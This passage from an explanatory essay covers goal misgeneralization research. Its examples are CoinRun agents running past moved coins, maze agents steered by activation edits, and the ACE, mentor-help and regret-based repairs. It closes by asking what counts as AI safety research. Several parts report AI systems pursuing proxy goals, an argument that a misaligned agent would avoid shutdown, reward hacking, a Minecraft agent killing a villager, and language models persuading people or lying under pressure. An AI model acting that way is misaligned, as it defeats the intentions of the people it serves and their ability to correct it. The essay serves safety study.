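In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They used almost 100 million training levels and averaged the results over ten training runs. The agent trained with the coin at the end again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle.

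They also made the coin invisible, and the agent collected it almost exactly as often as before. This is more direct evidence than the comparison with a blind script, because an agent even slightly attracted to the coin should have collected it less often when it was invisible.

Shah and colleagues then varied the range of coin positions in training instead of the share of levels with a moved coin. When coins were spread over just the rightmost 20 percent of the level, agents learned to collect them anywhere in it, including the left half, where they had never seen one. The positions came in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so these agents seem to have trained with only three. Kirk and colleagues had seen no reason to expect such extrapolation from standard RL methods. Perhaps it worked here because the agents already had the skills to reach most places in a level, and training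 only had to rule out a proxy.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly, to cover any learning system. They also require the system to be capable of the *intended* task in the new setting. They count it as capable if a little extra training, or a better prompt in the case of a language model, would get it to do the task. This requirement excludes an agent that runs to the end of the level because it can't reach the coin. They call their definition of a capability provisional, and it depends heavily on how much training counts as "a little".

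### Is this anything new?

Machine learning researchers already used the term "spurious correlation" for a pattern that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of wolves that all contain snow labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. CoinRun's agents seem to have made the same kind of error by learning to head for the end of the level instead of the coin.

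Shah and colleagues accept the comparison. They list the wolf classifier as an example of goal misgeneralization, with detecting snow as the learned goal, and describe goal misgeneralization as a subset of robustness failures. They think it deserves its own name because a system that stays coherent can do more damage than one that breaks. Their best evidence comes from an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalized repeatedly. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

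CoinRun doesn't show that pursuing the wrong goal competently is worse than incompetence. An agent that runs past the coin gets zero, the same as one that falls onto a saw. Running right is a fairly good strategy even when the coin has moved, since it works more than half the time. The experiment shows that a skill can generalize when the intended goal doesn't, but the claim that this is worse than incompetence has to rest on other cases and on arguments about more powerful systems. Including the wolf classifier weakens that claim further, because a classifier that detects snow instead of wolves isn't obviously more dangerous than one that guesses.

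A better reason to distinguish the two failures is that they may need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is worth achieving. If the second model is biased, improving the first makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing. Measures that normally help generalization could then be useless or harmful. This is a more concrete version of Mikulik's argument, and it applies directly to benchmarks that reward generalization.

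### Did anyone specify the coin?

The training levels gave the agent no evidence that the goal was the coin rather than the end of the level. People would guess the coin because they know what coins are for in video games, but the agent didn't have that knowledge. On this view, the experiment only confirms that an agent can't learn a distinction it never encounters, as Hubinger had warned.

Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but they argue that this is the problem, because the true reward can't be identified from training and complex environments are full of proxies. By 2022 the team was calling the failure "unavoidable" in CoinRun and Maze if the learning algorithm's built-in biases don't match what the designers want.

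Some of the disagreement is about the word "specified". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes CoinRun's goal as correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. That reward rule is correct on any level, but the training levels never separated the coin from the wall, so the data didn't determine which one was the goal. The failure differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a badly written reward, because the CoinRun agent scores poorly on a correct one.

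The objection is much weaker when training does contain the missing information. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so they concentrated on shields. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. These agents had received rewards for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

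So even when training contains evidence about the true goal, an agent can learn the proxy if pursuing it loses little reward, as in the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

### Does "goal" say too much?

The CoinRun agent's behavior could also be a skilled reflex. The agent moves right and jumps over obstacles, and the wall test suggests that it isn't heading for any particular place. Its actor and critic don't favor the same thing. Calling "move right" a goal may lead readers to imagine planning or desire that nobody has found in the network.

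The researchers disclaim most of this. Koch and colleagues do not assume that the agent represents its goal internally, and the 2022 version says that the work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues write that their definition doesn't require a "desire" to pursue a goal. The reflex description also fits the maze experiment less well. To reach the top right corner of a new maze, an agent has to find a route and sometimes move away from the corner, so "it is going to the corner" predicts its path much better than any single direction would.

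The CoinRun measurements would be the same if the result were described without the word "goal", as "retaining the skill and producing the wrong outcome". The word matters more when the researchers discuss danger. Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent with the wrong objective could do arbitrarily badly and note that the best policy for most reward functions avoids being shut down. A system that plans well enough to see shutdown as an obstacle would therefore avoid it. An agent that runs right gives no reason to expect this behavior, so CoinRun doesn't support this part of the argument.

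The experiments also can't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and the Procgen team did the same. More systematic work has started. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in more than 100 ways and tests each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to find out whether the training predicts which goal an agent will pursue.

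### Variety in the right feature

OpenAI addressed overfitting by training agents on more levels, which worked for skill. The agents that ran past the coin had learned to cross levels they had never seen. But the coin was in the same place in all 100,000 of their training levels, so they would have learned nothing new about the goal from another 100,000 of the same kind. Varying the coin's position in 2 percent of levels did far more to teach agents to pursue the coin.

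This complicates the view that CoinRun was robustness research from the start. An agent almost has to generalize well in the way the benchmark measured before it can show goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on only a hundred levels would more often have died before it could run past the coin. CoinRun's score also couldn't have revealed the problem, since getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earn the same score.

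Yet the repair was also a form of variety, the method OpenAI had promoted. A defender of the robustness reading can fairly say that CoinRun had the right idea but applied it to the wrong feature, or at least to too few features. It is hard, though, to know in advance which features to vary. In CoinRun, a researcher can look at a few levels and notice that the coin never moves. But Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, and that keeps booking restaurants after the pandemic begins. The absence of a pandemic was one of countless constant conditions in its training that nobody thought to vary.

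In Procgen's original Maze game, OpenAI placed the cheese at random, so an agent had to learn to find it. But OpenAI put the coin at the end of every level in the original CoinRun, so an agent trained on that game could ignore the coin.

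## Later attempts to explain and repair the failure in the same games

A designer who notices that the coin never moves can repair the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in training. Later research mostly addresses the harder case, in which nobody knows in advance which feature the agent relies on. Some studies examine the internals of trained agents to find out what they respond to, and others try to correct the agents. This work has taught safety researchers a fair amount beyond the original demonstration, although several of the results are negative and nearly all come from small networks.

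### Reading a CoinRun network

One of these studies came from OpenAI a year before the coin experiment. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Procgen co-author Jacob Hilton and four colleagues examined a network they had trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps. One of the four was Chris Olah, a lead author of the 2016 agenda. They expected RL to play a part in increasingly influential AI systems, so they wanted to be able to scrutinize RL models and understand how they might fail. This is much closer to a safety motive than anything in the papers that introduced the games.

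The researchers examined which parts of the screen raised or lowered the critic's estimate of success. When a network processes an image, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. They raised one layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and added up how much each one contributed to the estimate. When they compressed the layer into a few combined features, several matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

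"Understanding RL Vision" tested the buzzsaw feature by deleting it. If v is the feature's direction in activation space, multiplying the next layer's weights by P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes everything along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The edited agent failed because of buzzsaws in 12.76 percent of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37 percent, and its other failures barely changed, so the feature did roughly what it appeared to do. However, making the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent raised the buzzsaw failure rate to 32.20 percent, so the network had other ways of detecting them.

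Hilton and colleagues also proposed a "diversity hypothesis": features that people can interpret tend to appear if and only if the training levels are varied enough. They trained two agents on each of seven training sets, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. These are averages over their results:

| Training levels | Unseen levels solved (percent) | Features judged interpretable (percent) |
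|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

The trend is clear, but the ratings behind it are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The researchers could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

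The network had a feature for coins, and coins usually raised the critic's estimate. Yet the same agent ran past the coin when Koch and colleagues tested it in 2021. Finding a coin detector in a network therefore doesn't show that the agent will go to the coin, even if coins raise the critic's estimate.

Hilton and colleagues had come close to explaining the failure. They noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could divide the credit between them in many ways. If the estimate should rise by 2 percent when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 percent for each, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. They mentioned this ambiguity to explain some odd readings, and the 2021 experiment then showed how it could affect behavior.

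Newer studies of CoinRun networks are less informative about goals. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent but trains them on only 10 levels, far fewer than Hilton's agents needed before most of their features became interpretable. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) uses 3,000 CoinRun agents to predict from an agent's weights how well it will play unseen levels. Those levels keep the coin in its usual place, so the prediction concerns the agent's skill rather than its goal.

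### Steering a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal that a Procgen Maze agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent with the cheese always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In each maze, the agent had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner.

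The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so it did not simply ignore cheese. Its choice also depended on the maze. A statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

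About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, that were active at the cheese's position. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

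Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent without retraining it. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent it towards the matching part of the maze. They measured this control by averaging the probability of each correct move along the direct path to a chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.695 per move, an agent has less than a 3 percent chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move. Placing real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other circuits for finding cheese that they hadn't identified.

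The researchers had less success repairing the failure itself. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and they built a similar vector for the top right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and adding the corner vector made it more likely to go to the corner, so both edits made the original problem worse. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector might have repaired it, but neither worked as hoped.

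### What one agent can show

Most of these findings come from a single network, and another training run could have produced a different one. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified Procgen Maze, where one run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They were re-examining an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Part of the original setup favored gems, because shrinking the screen image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20 percent of the time.

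With that corrected, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who examined a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young looked for regularities across 108 agents. They built mazes similar to Procgen's and trained the agents to reach one object or two different objects in succession. They then gave each agent a choice between every pair of 24 objects, most of which it had never been rewarded for reaching.

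They tested whether a single score per object could summarize an agent's choices. In their model, the probability that an agent picks object A over object B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the objects' scores, so an object that scores one point higher is chosen about 73 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences outside training were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this.

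Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training through the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw in their maze. Neither preference seems likely to be a general rule.

### ACE and the changed levels

The boldest claim of a repair comes from *CoinRun*, the 2023 paper that compared the standard agent with a blind script. Its subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", and its method is called ACE, for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The procedure has five steps:

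1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, which provide examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations.
2. It plays 50 levels with moved coins, mostly running right, and records the first 50 steps of each. It receives no reward on these levels.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two possible reward rules that both fit the training data. Here one rule amounted to "reach the right-hand end" and the other to "get the coin".
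4. A person sees a typical high-scoring image for each rule and chooses the coin.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen rule as its reward.

Another version, called "prudent", skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two rules. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Coins collected (percent) | Lead over the blind script (points) |
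|---|---|---|
| Blind script | 55.50 | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42 | 9.92 |
| ACE with human choice | 71.70 | 16.20 |

The paper describes the result as a more than fourfold improvement, a figure that compares how far each agent outperformed the script. The ACE agent's coin collection rate was 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's, but it still missed 28.30 percent of the coins, so "solving" is too strong a word. It sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is good evidence that its goal had changed.

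ACE also depended on access to the changed levels. Langosco and colleagues tested agents that had never seen a moved coin, whereas ACE recorded such levels, used them to work out its two rules and then trained on more of them. Without those images, nothing in its data would have distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the wall. The experiment shows that an agent can correct its goal after arriving in a new setting if it can explore there safely and somebody can answer its question. Exploration is harmless in a video game, but the agent running a power grid in the 2016 agenda could cause a blackout during step 2.

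Two of the five authors, including first author Stuart Armstrong, had a commercial interest in the result. They worked at Aligned AI Limited, and the paper describes ACE as a proprietary algorithm. It doesn't explain how ACE finds the two rules, which is the difficult part. Choosing between two rules takes one bit of human feedback, and choosing among a thousand would take only about ten bits, but the feedback helps only if the right rule is among the candidates.

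### Agents that ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues used CoinRun to test whether an agent can tell when it needs help, an ability sought in the 2016 agenda. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second on levels with moved coins, to stand in for a human expert. The first agent then played levels with moved coins, and the expert chose its next action whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold.

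The researchers set the thresholds using ordinary levels. For example, they recorded the probability of the agent's most likely action at each step, and had the agent ask for help whenever that probability fell into the lowest 20 percent of the recorded range. They tried five such measures on 1,000 levels. All five raised the score, even when the agent rarely asked for help, and they worked about equally well.

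However, the agent usually asked for help at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level, and most often asked at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better, probably because it got more help early on. Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what normal inputs look like and flags unusual ones. The detector improved on the five measures but only matched random asking.

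To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two controllers directly on the changed levels to decide when to call the expert. The one that saw the screen called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other saw only the first agent's internal summary of the screen. It called the expert 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4 percent when it wasn't, and mostly asked for help near ledges. Both did far better than asking at random.

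Trinh and colleagues suspect that the first agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. Hilton and colleagues did find a coin feature, but it was in the third layer of a different network, while the controller used a layer near the output. An agent might detect the coin early and then discard the information. If so, an alarm that relies on the agent's uncertainty will miss anything that never mattered to its reward.

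A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), cites the 2016 agenda in its opening sentences and extends the test to 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen. These include CoinRun, where the difficulty changes rather than the position of the coin. Each step of help now deducts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert averages 0.1 points per step and α is 0.5, the agent loses 0.05 points for each step of help.

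Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask an expert for help, and none came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. A controller trained with access to the expert and the test levels did substantially better in 10 environments, so there is a lot of room for improvement. These negative results are useful because they show that Procgen agents can benefit from help, but that current methods are poor at detecting when they need it.

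### Choosing levels by regret

Another approach tries to use regret to find the important levels during training. Regret is the best return any policy could get on a level minus the current policy's return. If returns run from 0 to 1, a policy that always runs right has zero regret when the coin is at the end, and a regret of about 1 when it safely passes a coin it could have collected. An algorithm that looks for high regret should find levels with moved coins, without anyone having to specify that the coin's position matters.

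Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an idealized version of this. Suppose an adversary always picks the levels with the highest regret, and training gets the agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret. If the agent can see the whole level, its return will be at most ε below the best possible on any mix of levels from the same space. Ordinary training on a fixed mix has no such guarantee.

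They tested two practical versions. Prioritized level replay works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of levels from the usual distribution and estimate the agent's regret on each, without training on them.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store.
3. At other times, draw levels from the store, train the agent on them with PPO and update their regret.

The second version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps those with high regret. Both versions need an estimate of the best possible return, which is either the highest score the agent has achieved on the level or the true maximum, which can be computed in small games but rarely elsewhere.

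The experiments used three purpose-built grid worlds rather than Procgen or CoinRun. These worlds resemble the altered Procgen games, including Keys and Chests. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training went wrong unless about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret methods all succeeded with 1 percent. ACCEL with the true maximum did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The maze result for ordinary training suggests that moving the coin in 2 percent of levels, which worked in CoinRun, may not be enough in other games.

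In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from past scores. The agent rarely got a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated both that return and the agent's regret. Regret-based methods also assume that the reward is correct on unusual levels and that the generator can produce them. When no training level separated the cheese from the corner, ACCEL succeeded only if its random edits could create one that did. The original CoinRun generator never moves the coin, so these methods could not use it to find levels that expose the failure.

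### From game agents to language models

There is little evidence that these lessons carry over to language-model agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers general-purpose AI, and it illustrates the related problem of a badly specified goal with an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. For goal misgeneralization, however, the report uses the coin experiment, in which the agent plays a video game.

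Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found a similar failure in a much larger agent that had learned to play Minecraft from videos. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk and punched it to death. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but it could also be called a failure to recognize a villager. Safety researchers had the same dispute about the panda in 2019. The result suggests that such errors aren't confined to very small networks.

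Some of the methods also work on language models. Mini and colleagues cite three papers on steering language models by adding vectors to their activations, and one of those papers shares several authors with theirs. But these results don't show that a language model stores a goal in a few readable channels, as the maze agent partly did.

The closest counterpart to the maze work is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). It uses probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to study a language-model agent moving around a grid. On 15-by-15 grids, the probes' best estimate of the goal's position was typically less than two squares off, which shows that the activations contain at least coarse information about where the goal is. Showing that an agent *uses* such information requires an intervention,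 like swapping activations in the maze study.

Definitions carry over to other systems more easily. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test of intention and applies it first to CoinRun agents and then to language models. Roughly, an agent intended to get the coin if it would have acted differently had the coin been guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent fails because it runs right whether or not the coin is guaranteed, while an agent trained with coins in many positions passes. The test assumes that the environment can be changed in this way and that the observer and the agent share a model of how the environment works. Both assumptions are easier to defend in a platform game than in a conversation.

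There seems to be no reliable way to catch a language-model agent that pursues the wrong goal over a long task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, considers models that grade each intermediate step of a system's work. The evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, and according to the survey, it doesn't show that they would detect a wrong objective across a long series of actions. CoinRun illustrates the difficulty, because an agent that runs past the coin may still time every jump correctly.

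Brown and Young studied successive stages of training because developers also train frontier models in stages, but they call their mazes a deliberately controlled toy setting. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect large models to vary with the random seed too, but point out that it would be infeasible to repeat their experiment on frontier models, since they trained 512 maze agents to find one outlier.

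## What makes research count as safety research?

Langosco, Koch and their colleagues moved the coin to study a danger, so few people would object to calling their experiments safety research. The original benchmarks are harder to place, because people use at least four different tests for the label:

- Purpose: the authors set out to prevent harm.
- Filing: people who work on AI safety treat the research as part of their field.
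- Problem: the research addresses something on a recognized list of safety problems.
- Differential effect: the research advances safety more than it advances capabilities.

### Purpose

CoinRun and Procgen don't meet the purpose test, judging by what OpenAI published. Cobbe and colleagues set out to study overfitting, and they give no safety motive for either benchmark. Part of their purpose seems to have been scientific. They write in the announcement of CoinRun that it had already helped clarify a longstanding puzzle in RL. Someone can want to understand why agents fail on new levels without having a view on whether the answer will make AI safer or more capable.

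The purpose test is practical because anyone can apply it on the day a paper appears, but it is also easy to game. If Cobbe and colleagues had added a paragraph about self-driving cars, they would have put a safety motive on record without changing any experiment.

Research can also have effects very different from its purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, and training rewards the system for producing the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, applied this to deep RL in 2017 to teach goals that are hard to specify as a reward. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. Under the purpose test, the 2017 work counts as safety research, however much it helped make language models useful and popular.

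### Filing

Safety researchers in 2019 regarded robustness as part of their subject. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2018) gave one issue a title about why AI safety should focus on robustness, and listed robustness among the field's research priorities in the title of another. This doesn't settle how the field regarded CoinRun and Procgen.

The titles of the newsletter's issues are weak evidence of what counted as safety research. The issue that highlighted Safety Gym has "benchmarking safe exploration" in its title, while Procgen appears in none of the next dozen titles. In 2021, an issue was titled "Experiments that demonstrate failures of objective robustness", after the experiments with the moved coin. But a title covers only an issue's main items, and some titles are about plain capabilities work, such as mastering Atari and Go with learned models of the games. In the Christmas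 2019 issue, Shah put some papers under "Technical AI alignment" and others under "Other progress in AI", so a summary in the newsletter didn't make a paper safety research.

That Christmas issue also included an annual comparison of AI safety organizations, written to help donors choose between them. The 2019 edition covers research from December 2018 to November 2019 and lists about a hundred sources. CoinRun came out within that period but is not on the list. Procgen came out a few days after the period ended.

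The list also omits Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019 with "safety" in its name, so CoinRun's absence is weaker evidence that it wasn't safety research. The reviewer warned that they hadn't had time to cover a lot of the research. They were also willing to include projects with no stated safety motive, such as a research program to build a helpful assistant in Minecraft, which they thought would require progress on working out what people want.

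The most interesting entry for CoinRun is *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, in which Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of levels and counted catastrophes on unseen ones. They tried averaging the predictions of several networks and adding a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These methods greatly reduced catastrophes in a simple grid world but not in CoinRun. However, disagreement among the networks helped predict whether a CoinRun agent was a few steps from a catastrophe, and the agent could use this to decide when to ask a person to step in.

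The donors' review tagged this paper as machine learning safety. So within about seven months of its release, CoinRun had been used in an experiment that at least one outside reviewer counted as safety research, even though nobody had moved the coin. But the reviewer wasn't very impressed. They pointed out that the hazard in the grid world, lava, was the same in training and testing, and suspected that the agents touched it because the penalty was too small. This criticism is close to the complaint that CoinRun's own test involves no distributional shift.

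Shah also reviewed alignment work from 2018 and 2019, drawing on roughly 500 articles. The review's discussion of robustness includes the main criticism from the CoinRun paper, that RL often has no split between training and test. But Shah thought an AI system couldn't be expected to avoid every mistake, since people can't either. Shah thought safety required a system that reliably *tries* to do what people want. On that view, an agent that falls into a pit while trying to reach the coin isn't the main worry.

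Shah admitted to barely covering interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy, mainly from not having followed those fields. Uncertainty estimation and adversarial examples are central to robustness research, so the filing test depends heavily on what a few people had time to read. On balance, it suggests that the field accepted CoinRun's topic but mostly ignored the benchmark.

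### Problem

Whether CoinRun passes the problem test depends on which list of safety problems is used. It doesn't match distributional shift as Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016, because its training and test levels come from the same source. It fits better under a broader heading such as robustness. In 2018, DeepMind's safety team divided the field into specification (defining what the system should do), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). An agent that masters 500 levels but fails on the next one lacks robustness in the everyday sense.

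But robustness is a broad category. A spam filter that misses a new kind of spam lacks it, and so does a translation program that struggles with slang. If working on such failures is enough to count as safety research, then most of machine learning counts, because most of it is about getting systems to do well on cases they haven't seen.

The boundary is different in the title of another 2019 issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, which divides beneficial AI into competence, alignment and coping with impacts. CoinRun measures competence under that division, so someone who cares about beneficial AI in general could count it as safety research, but someone who uses "safety" to mean alignment would not.

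Even a good match with a listed problem shows only that a paper is on the right topic, since one paper on that problem might solve it while another mostly makes agents better at games.

### Differential effect

The differential-effect test tries to deal with this by comparing what a piece of research does for safety with what it does for capabilities. The idea was in circulation when OpenAI released the benchmarks. The 2019 review for donors reasons that without research that neglects safety, there would be little danger and little hurry. It draws three consequences:

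- Safety research is less valuable to the extent that it also enhances capabilities.
- Capabilities research is more valuable if it steers other researchers towards areas where safety is easier to achieve.
- Safety results that ordinary capabilities research would produce anyway are less attractive to fund. The example is self-driving cars, whose makers have strong reasons to prevent crashes.

The second consequence is the most favorable to CoinRun. If the benchmark persuaded RL researchers to test agents on unseen levels, it made the field's failures easier to notice. The third counts against it, because companies that sell robots also have a commercial reason to make them work in customers' homes.

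Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) developed the idea in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They accept that safety and capability are hard to disentangle, because a more intelligent system may understand better what people consider harmful but also be better at causing harm. They therefore want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. A method that makes a system somewhat safer and much more capable could leave the world worse off, because the added capability brings new dangers and brings them sooner. They call such side effects "capabilities externalities".

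Their paper includes a questionnaire for researchers. One question is whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study, and another is whether it helps with general goals such as efficiency, planning and sequential decision making. Procgen would do badly here, because RL is the study of sequential decision making and Cobbe and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure sample efficiency as well as generalization.

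### Measuring the overlap

A questionnaire leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever fills it in. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), with Hendrycks among them, tried to measure the overlap in *Safetywashing*. They use that word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They took dozens of language models and compared each model's results on safety benchmarks with its general capability:

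1. Collect every model's scores on a set of ordinary capability benchmarks, covering things like knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.
2. Put the scores on a common scale. If model i scores x_ij on benchmark j, its standardized score is z_ij = (x_ij − mean of j) / (standard deviation of j).
3. Combine them into one number per model, c_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + …, with weights chosen so that this number captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured roughly three quarters.
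4. Rank the models by c_i and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compute the correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if they agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

Scores on many safety benchmarks turned out to be closely correlated with capability. Hilton co-authored one of these benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests models for common misconceptions. Its correlation with capability was around 0.8, so a developer could raise a model's score just by making the model more capable. On other benchmarks, more capable models scored worse. One example is a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, where knowing less counts as safer.

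The results on calibration are the most useful for thinking about CoinRun. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 70 percent confident and is right 70 percent of the time, and another is always 95 percent confident and is right 95 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 and the second has a score of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, because the second model is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked capability very closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did so much less.

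The 2016 agenda's two demands divide in a similar way. Performing well in new conditions looks a lot like capability. Detecting when the system is failing looks more like something that needs its own research, and CoinRun and Procgen don't score it.

One reasonable objection to the method is that a correlation across existing models doesn't show that capability caused the safety score, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. Another is that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthwhile, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. A property can also matter enormously for safety while rising with capability, so the study is better evidence about where extra safety research would make a difference than about which properties keep people safe.

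In *The MASK Benchmark*, a 2025 follow-up, Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues applied the lesson to honesty. They first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then gave it a reason to say something else and checked whether it contradicted itself. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. A benchmark that only checked whether answers were true would not have distinguished accuracy from honesty.

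### Procgen under the same test

Nobody seems to have run this analysis on Procgen, but scores on unseen levels rose with network size, which suggests that they mostly track capability. The evidence is thin because OpenAI compared only four networks, whose scores would rise in exact order of size by chance one time in 24.

The 2020 competition allows another rough check, using a team's score with unlimited training levels as a proxy for general ability at the games. The table ranks four entries by that score, by their score with only 200 training levels, and by how little the limit lowered their score.

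| Entry | Unlimited levels | 200 levels | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joao Schapke | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| MSRL | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Organizers' baseline | 4 | 4 | 3 |

For n entries, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. D is 2 between the first two columns of ranks, so their correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. D is 10 between the unlimited score and the smallest loss, so their correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0.

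Four entries can't establish much, especially when one is in the table because it was unusual. But the pattern makes sense, because the score on unseen levels, which the competition rewarded, goes up when an agent gets better at everything. The loss from having few training levels might be closer to a property separate from general ability. Even so, the two may not be fully separate, because in CoinRun the larger network had the smaller gap at 500 levels.

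There are also two reasons to doubt that this comparison works for Procgen. First, the same language model can be tested on every benchmark, so it makes sense to talk about its general capability. Procgen researchers usually train a separate agent for each game, so they are ranking training methods rather than systems that someone might deploy. Second, Ren and colleagues could compare safety scores with capability benchmarks that measured something else. In Procgen, both scores would measure how well an agent plays unseen levels, so correlating them is nearly circular.

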